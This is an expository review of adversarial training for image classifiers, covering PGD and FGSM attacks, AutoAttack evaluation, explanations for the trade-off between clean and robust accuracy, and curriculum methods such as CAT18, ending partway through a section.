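# Curriculum and loss-smoothing methods in adversarial training, and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

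## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist small changes that an attacker makes to its inputs. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial training produces such altered images while the model is learning and trains the model on them. The resulting models withstand attack far better than ordinary ones, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Since 2018, researchers have tried to reduce these extra mistakes by starting with easy attacks and moving on to hard ones, by smoothing the loss that training minimises, and by fitting the attack to each training image.

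An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit is called the radius, written ε. In most of this research, it caps the change to each pixel, so an attacker can alter every pixel by up to ε. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. Formally, an image $z$ is an adversarial example for an image $x$ with true label $y$ if $z$ is a valid image, the model gives $z$ a label other than $y$, and $\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\|z-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel.

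Such small changes do so much damage because an image has so many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with $n$ even though no value changes by more than ε, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values.

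### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

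The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the radius that raises the loss most. The maximum loss is the image's adversarial loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the average adversarial loss low. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model on each image in a batch, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, updates the weights by one step, and repeats with the next batch.

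A model with a very small adversarial loss on an image is safe from every permitted change to that image, including changes found by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack has to approximate the answer. Mądry and colleagues checked how rough the approximation was by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar loss values, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a point with much higher loss. A theorem by Danskin justifies training on the attacked images when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

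### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full radius in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

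$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that has gone beyond the radius back to its edge. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. It usually starts from a random point within the radius.

An invented image of two pixels, with brightness levels 100 and 150, shows the difference. Let the radius be 8 levels and the PGD step 5 levels, start PGD at the image itself, and suppose that the loss depends on the changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ as

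$$L = 2 + 0.2\,\delta_1 + 0.4\,\delta_2 - 0.1\,\delta_2^2$$

The gradient is $(0.2,\; 0.4 - 0.2\,\delta_2)$. At the original image it equals (0.2, 0.4), and both signs are positive.

- FGSM moves both pixels up by 8, to (108, 158). The loss drops from 2.0 to 0.4, so the attack has made the image easier for the model.
- The first PGD step moves both pixels up by 5, to (105, 155), and the loss rises to 2.5.
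- There the gradient is (0.2, −0.6), so the second step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, to (110, 150). The first pixel is now 10 levels from its original value, and the projection returns it to 108. At (108, 150) the loss is 3.6.

The highest loss within the radius is 4.0, at (108, 152), and PGD with this step size never reaches it. From the third step on, the second pixel alternates between 155 and 150, and the loss between 3.1 and 3.6. On a model whose gradient keeps the same signs throughout the radius, FGSM would find the maximum in its single step. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this is true of logistic regression, a linear model for two classes. Deep networks come close to this only at small radii.

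The choice of attack therefore matters for training too. Madry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius learned to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Unless stated otherwise, "adversarial training" below means training at a fixed radius against a multi-step attack.

### Two accuracies, and what the second depends on

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs the images within a specified radius.

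Most of the experiments use three sets of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and its usual radius is 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred, and the usual radius for both is 8/255. Small convolutional networks suffice for MNIST. Experiments on the CIFAR sets commonly use residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers. The common choices are PreActResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-34-10, where the final 10 means that the layers are ten times as wide as in the basic design.

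One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255, shows how far the figure depends on the attack:

| Attack at radius 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Anyone who reported only the second row could present this network as almost immune.

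The radius matters just as much. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method reached robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 76.14% at 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 42.43% at 8/255, all under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Robust accuracy stops being meaningful at very large radii because, as Mądry and colleagues remark, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey. Because results depend on the radius, some recent work reports several radii, such as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which uses 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

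Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test data while it still rises on training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, saw a CIFAR-10 network's robust test accuracy peak at 56.8% under ten-step PGD and fall to 48.6% by the end of training.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

An attack can fail because it searched badly, even when the model is not robust. This happens with gradient masking, where the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack's search and the model looks more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one major conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks, designed to get around it, broke six of the seven completely and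 the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences that did not rely on gradient masking.

They also listed signs of masking. The test is flawed if FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, if attacks that use no gradients beat attacks that do, if random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if a much larger radius doesn't help the attacker.

Masking needs no intent on the designer's part. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one form of it to plain arithmetic. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and picks the highest. Multiplying all scores by a large constant changes no decision, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no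 direction to follow. Their alternative loss divides the scale out:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy had 79.67% accuracy under their version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% when the attack used a variant of the new loss.

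They built AutoAttack from these parts, and it needs no tuning by the user. Two of its four attacks are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with each loss. Both start with large steps, and when progress stalls they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, a half-step from (108, 150) leads to (108, 152.5) and a loss of 3.975, almost the maximum. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

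Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. One model fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, and another from 31.4% to zero. Robust accuracies measured with PGD alone should therefore be adjusted downward, by an amount that varies from model to model. Many early claims about curricula rest on such measurements. For example, the robust accuracy quoted above as 42.43% for 8/255 was 51.31% under 50-step PGD.

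AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. AutoAttack's settings also affect the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB to save computing time, and its accuracies were about half a point higher than the official ones. A model that withstands AutoAttack is not necessarily robust. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench has a separate column for cases in which another attack lowered accuracy further. For one CIFAR-10 entry, accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

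On the same leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14% and 44.04%, and the leading entry, which was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the leading entry has only 75.22% and 42.67%. Perfect robust accuracy isn't a sensible target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts human accuracy on AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images at around 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its label.

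### Curriculum learning, and why it suits adversarial training

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) proposes training a model on easy examples first and hard ones later, as pupils are taught. In the formal version, a parameter λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and each example $z$ has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ that controls how often it appears. Easy examples have the most weight at first. As λ rises, no weight falls and the mix of examples becomes more diverse. At λ = 1 all weights are equal, so training ends on the full data.

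They suspected that this works like a continuation method in optimisation, which first minimises a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually removes the smoothing. The early, smooth version would lead the weights towards a good region, and the later versions would refine their position. In one test, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It made the fewest errors when it spent the first half of the training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that saw both sets mixed from the start did significantly worse, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

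A curriculum needs a measure of difficulty to rank the examples and a schedule for introducing harder ones. In their survey *Curriculum Learning*, Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) say that ranking is a common obstacle, since a collection of photographs doesn't come sorted by difficulty. They also note that doing the opposite and emphasizing hard examples has improved results under some conditions.

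In adversarial training the obstacle largely disappears, because the trainer makes the examples. The trainer can produce an easier example from the same image by using a smaller radius, fewer PGD steps or an attack that stops early. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) give this as a reason why curricula work well here. An easier start is also desirable because, when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD from the outset, some learned nothing and gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary images.

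Trainers can change the standard recipe by varying the attacks over time, for example by using one-step attacks in the first passes through the data and ten-step attacks in the last. They can also vary the attack between examples, for instance with a radius of 2/255 for an ambiguous picture and 8/255 for a clear one. Another option is to make the loss smoother, so that its gradient changes more slowly. Smoothness as the weights change makes the outer minimisation easier, while smoothness as the input changes makes the model's response to an attack more predictable. These choices interact. A small radius early in training makes the attacks easier and can also make the loss smoother as the weights change, so we can't tell from a gain alone which of the two effects produced it.

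## Why robust models lose clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on nearly every photographic benchmark, and researchers still disagree about why. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several rival explanations and describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The cause matters for curricula because a curriculum changes only which attacks the model is trained on at each stage. A better ordering of attacks might remove the trade-off if it arises because training fails to reach a model with high clean and robust accuracy, but not if it is inherent in the images.

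### A conflict in the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

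If $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless because its noise is far larger than η. But averaging all $d$ of them shrinks the noise to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time once η reaches $3/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 is enough.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, moves the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95%, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. A classifier with clean accuracy much higher than 95% can't be robust, because an attacked example of class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like an ordinary example of class −1 with a misleading one. Examples with a misleading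 strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature right, which is 19% of all examples. In general, a clean error of $q$ limits robust accuracy to $\frac{p}{1-p}\,q$. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so more data wouldn't help.

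Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Robust error is the sum of natural error, the share of clean images that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within the attack radius ε of its decision boundary. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

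The identity holds for any classifier and doesn't prove that lowering one error raises the other. Its practical use is that a trainer can weight the two parts separately. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, does this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change of answer within the radius, and it needs no label. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, and later papers call it β. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a radius of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack, they measured:

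| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Varying β traces a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. Lowering β from 5 to 1 gains five points of clean accuracy, so a curriculum that gains the same five points and loses six points of robust accuracy is no improvement over changing β. If the conflict between clean and robust accuracy lies in the data, the best possible curve is fixed, and a curriculum can at most help training reach it.

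The TRADES objective has known weaknesses. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that the second term, a KL divergence, pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the model misclassifies the clean image. *THAT* (2021) points out that when there are many classes, those with almost zero probability make up most of this term.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a more basic objection to the artificial problem, arguing that its attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature of a class +1 example is already misleading and the attacker reverses the weak feature too, everything about the example points to class −1, and a classifier that answers −1 is arguably right.

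### How far apart the classes are

Both artificial examples need classes that overlap or lie within reach of the attacker. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference at any pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness levels, while the usual attack radius is 8 levels. The other datasets gave similar results after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

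They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an image by at most $r$. The classifier picks the class nearest to the image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After an attack, it is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from any other, so its own class is still no farther away than the rest.

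Building that classifier would require knowing every image a class could contain, and a trainer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. Pixel distance is also only a rough measure of whether two images show the same thing. In the human study described earlier, about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit its label, although such images remain far in pixel distance from every photograph of another class. Some conflict between clean and robust accuracy therefore remains at 8/255, but probably not enough to explain robust accuracies near 50%.

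Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to poor generalisation instead. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, so it achieved both high clean and high robust accuracy on images it had seen. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised TRADES with β = 3 from 85.55% to 86.43% clean accuracy and from 46.63% to 49.01% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. With standard adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy to 85.20% but lowered robust accuracy to 43.07%.

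### Too few training images

A gap between training and test results suggests a shortage of data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse, even when the learner could represent a perfect model.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, so the smallest solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first two coordinates of the test inputs have means of zero and variances of 1 and 10,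 the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough examples to determine all three weights, this harm disappears.

Adversarial training adds examples in much the same way, so the theory implies that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and it reduced clean accuracy only as they added images. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an analysis by Min and colleagues in which, with a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero. The loss remains when the attacker is strong enough to change the true label.

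If robust models lose clean accuracy because they have too little training data, unlabelled images should help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both the original and the extra images. With 500,000 extra images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% clean accuracy and from 45.8% to 58.5% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. An ordinarily trained network had 95.2% clean accuracy, so the extra images recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy. The leaderboard entry trained on 300 million synthetic images comes within about a point of the clean accuracy of the ordinary network listed there, though the two may differ in more than their data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data.

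Limited training data is the best-supported explanation, since adding data has raised both clean and robust accuracy by large amounts. On this explanation, curricula would help only modestly, because they add no images. A curriculum could still steer training towards a better model among the many that fit the same images, but this gain should shrink as the training set grows.

More data can't separate classes that overlap. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that on data from overlapping Gaussian clusters, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited examples, except in one special case. Clean accuracy does not fall when the perturbation radius is zero.

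### A radius too large for some images

Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to using one perturbation radius for all images. An image near the class boundary may end up well inside another class when attacked at the full radius. Training then teaches the model to give that region the wrong label, which lowers accuracy on the clean images that belong there.

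They illustrate this with two Gaussian classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma)$. Ordinary training fits the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, and the classifier picks the class under which $x$ is more likely. The log-likelihoods of the two classes differ by

$$\tfrac12 (x+\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x+\mu) - \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = 2\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

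so the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little.

In the adversarial version, an attacker first moves each point by a straight-line distance of up to ε to make it as unlikely as possible under its own class. For a point of class +1, the best move is $\delta^* = (\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and λ is chosen so that the move has length ε. The attacker moves points disproportionately in the low-variance directions, where a small shift lowers the likelihood most, so the fitted model has a larger variance there. Yang and Xu hold the total variance fixed at $k$, the trace of Σ, and conclude that the best fit in $d$ dimensions keeps the true mean but has covariance $(k/d)I$, with equal variance in every direction. The classifier becomes $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\mu)$.

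For $\mu = (1, 1)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4,\, 0.25)$, a classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top w)$ has clean error $\Phi\big(-\mu^\top w/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

- Ordinary training gives $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu = (0.25, 4)$. The ratio is $4.25/\sqrt{4.25} \approx 2.06$, and the clean error is 2.0%.
- The adversarial fit gives $w = \mu = (1, 1)$. The ratio is $2/\sqrt{4.25} \approx 0.97$, and the clean error is 16.6%.

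This formula gives $(k/d)I$ for every radius ε, but it is right only in the limit of very large radii. At ε = 0 there is no attack, and the best fit is the true Σ, which also satisfies the condition on the total variance. The formula is therefore wrong at zero and, by continuity, at small radii too. At very large radii, the attacked loss grows like $\varepsilon^2$ divided by twice the model's smallest variance. This growth is slowest when the smallest variance is as large as possible, which for a fixed total means that all the variances are equal.

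Fixing the total variance is also questionable. Attacked points are more spread out than clean ones, so an unconstrained fit would raise the total variance, and neural networks train without this constraint. The attacker in this example also pushes each point away from the centre of its own class instead of towards the boundary, and for many points this means away from the other class. The calculation therefore never uses the overstepping it is meant to illustrate.

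A better test is to look for the classifier with the lowest error under attack. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that for Gaussian classes and straight-line distance this classifier is linear. The attack reduces the numerator of the ratio above from $\mu^\top w$ to $\mu^\top w - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Maximising the new ratio gives

$$w = (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \kappa = \varepsilon/\|w\|_2,$$

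which turns gradually from $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ towards $\mu$ as the radius grows. In the example, the clean error is 2.0% at radius 0, 2.2% at 0.5 and 7.7% at 1. It approaches 16.6% only as the radius nears 1.41, where the attacker can move a class's centre onto the boundary. Yang and Xu's effect is therefore real in this setting, but small at small radii.

The trade-off also depends on the type of attack. For attacks that limit the change to each coordinate, as is usual for images, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the corresponding formula, with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in place of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In this example, such an attack shifts the class centre from (1, 1) to (1 − ε, 1 − ε), which has the same direction. The best robust classifier is therefore the ordinary one for every radius below 1, so robustness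 does not reduce clean accuracy.

For real images, Yang and colleagues' distances rule out the strongest version of the argument, in which another class's training photograph lies inside the radius. A weaker version, in which the attacked image crosses an ordinary model's decision boundary, remains plausible. It implies that gradually raising a radius shared by all images only postpones the damage, because training still ends with the full radius on every image. A lasting gain would need smaller radii for the images at risk, as in DAAT, the algorithm that Yang and Xu built on their example. Those images would probably then be less protected against attacks at the full radius.

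### Failures of training

A good model may also exist, with enough data to find it, and training may still miss it. Many methods minimise a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, $g_c$ and $g_a$, often point in different directions, so that a step along their average serves neither goal well. They measure the conflict as

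$$\|g_c\|_2 \, \|g_a\|_2 \, \big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

and prove that it is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. This is only an upper bound. It allows the conflict to grow with the radius but doesn't show that it does. The measure also mixes disagreement with the length of the gradients, so a model that is simply far from converging scores high.

As a remedy, they set a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient $g_c$. If $\cos(g_c, g_a)$ is below γ, they add just enough of $g_c$ to the adversarial gradient $g_a$ to reach the target. If it is above γ, they use $g_c$ alone. For example, if the two gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, and γ = 0.8, the update is $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$.

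On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they report that clean accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59% and robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 47.03% to 74.42%. The robust accuracy of 74.42% is hard to believe because it exceeds the leaderboard's best AutoAttack result and falls only to 70.33% when the radius quadruples to 32/255. Athalye and colleagues listed such a small drop at a much larger radius as one of the signs of gradient masking. The PGD attack may also be faulty. On the ResNet-34 baseline at 32/255, it left accuracy at 54.43% while single-step FGSM cut it to 8.8%, and a working PGD attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM. On CIFAR-100, where the tests included AutoAttack, Xue and colleagues found smaller gains.

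Evidence from *ExGrad* (October 2026) suggests that the clean gradient competes with robustness. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose as the weight on the clean gradient fell from 0.1 through zero to −0.2, where training subtracts that gradient. *ExGrad* interprets this as a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not as proof that fitting clean images does harm.

A fixed radius can also make training collapse without pushing any image into the wrong class. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, studied models trained with one-step attacks of a single size. When training at 8/255 collapsed, the model resisted FGSM at some sizes, such as 6/255, and failed at others, such as 2/255. It had learned to handle the points the training attack reached but not the space between them. Varying the size of the attack step helped prevent the collapse.

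Curricula have the most room to help if explanations of this kind are correct. If a large radius makes the two gradients conflict or the loss rough, starting with a weaker attack could lead to better weights and improve both clean and robust accuracy with the same images and the same final attack.

### Whether models learn hard examples too little or too much

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) disputes an assumption behind many remedies, that robust models fail on the hardest adversarial examples because they haven't learned them well enough. Wang and Liu measured how much the raw class scores of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 changed between each clean test image and its perturbed version. In an ordinarily trained model under random noise, the scores changed more on perturbed images that the model misclassified than on those it classified correctly,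 but in an adversarially trained model under 20-step PGD, they changed less on the misclassified images.

Adversarial training is meant to keep a model's outputs stable under attack, but the outputs were more stable on examples the model misclassified than on those it classified correctly. Wang and Liu conclude that training pushes stability too far on the misclassified examples. The model comes to treat the perturbation as noise, and the decision boundary ends up too close to the image. On this view, more training on the hardest attacks late in a curriculum would make the problem worse.

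The measurement can be interpreted more simply. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in scores to switch class, so failures will tend to show small changes however well the model has learned those images. The failures also include images that the model misclassifies without any attack, where an attacker has little left to change.

Wang and Liu's method adds a term that makes the model's scores change in proportion to the perturbation. Added to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 58.22%, while AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 25.02% to 24.88%. The gains are small, but robust accuracy was measured with a strong attack. The results don't settle the dispute over hard examples, because the term also smooths the model's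 response to input changes, which could help whichever side is right.

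## Training against weak attacks first and strong ones later

The simplest curricula keep the perturbation radius fixed and vary how thoroughly the attack searches within it. The attack is weak early in training and later comes close to the highest loss it can find. A 2018 method controls the attack's strength by its number of steps, while a 2019 method uses an estimate of how much further the attack could raise the loss.

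### Counting attack steps

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) addressed what researchers now call robust overfitting. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD from the start, robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell. They attributed the drop to the strength of the attacks used early in training. Later papers call their method CAT18 to distinguish it from a 2020 method with the same initials.

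Cai and colleagues use an attack called PGD($k$), which starts at the image and takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$. PGD(0) leaves the image unchanged, and PGD(1) is FGSM. The step sizes add up to $\varepsilon$, so the attack stays within the radius. They treat a larger $k$ as a stronger attack because smaller steps follow the loss more closely. This is only roughly true on the two-pixel image used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD, where the loss is 2.0 after PGD(0), 0.4 after PGD(1), 3.6 after PGD(2), 4.0 after PGD(4) and 3.98 after PGD(5).

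With steps this small, a pixel also reaches the edge of the radius only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack cannot correct a wrong step and still reach the edge. In tests on tabular cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that ten-step PGD with small steps was weaker than FGSM. PGD matched FGSM only at a step size of 0.05, five times the conventional step size, which is the radius divided by the number of steps.

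Training consists of lessons numbered from 0 to $K$. Cai and colleagues used $K=7$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and $K=10$ at 12/255 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Lesson $l$ repeats this loop:

1. Train for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on images attacked with PGD($l$).
2. Attack a separate validation set with each of PGD(0) to PGD($l$), and record the share of images that the model classifies correctly every time.
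3. If that share hasn't improved for ten epochs, restore the best weights and start lesson $l+1$.

Cai and colleagues report that the curriculum shortens training considerably, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Ignition Phase*. Each lesson ends with ten epochs whose weights the trainer discards, a total of 80 epochs over the eight CIFAR-10 lessons, and the validation attacks add further computation.

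### Forgetting, batch mixing and rounded pixels

The curriculum alone did not make models more robust, and Cai and colleagues traced part of the problem to forgetting. On SVHN, a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD(6) fell from almost 100% after lesson 7 to below 10% after lesson 9.

Forgetting on this scale suggests that the model was never robust. All these attacks have the same radius, so a model with a low loss throughout that radius would still withstand PGD(6) long after training against it. The model had more likely learned to handle the particular points that PGD(6) reaches. This also happened without a curriculum, when a DenseNet-161 trained on SVHN against PGD(10) alone reached 88% accuracy under that attack but only 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). PGD($k$) has no random start, which probably makes its end points easier to learn.

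To counter forgetting, CAT18 uses batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal shares of images attacked at every strength so far. In lesson $l$ the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l} \frac{1}{l+1} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(\theta, \mathrm{PGD}(i)(x), y\big)$$

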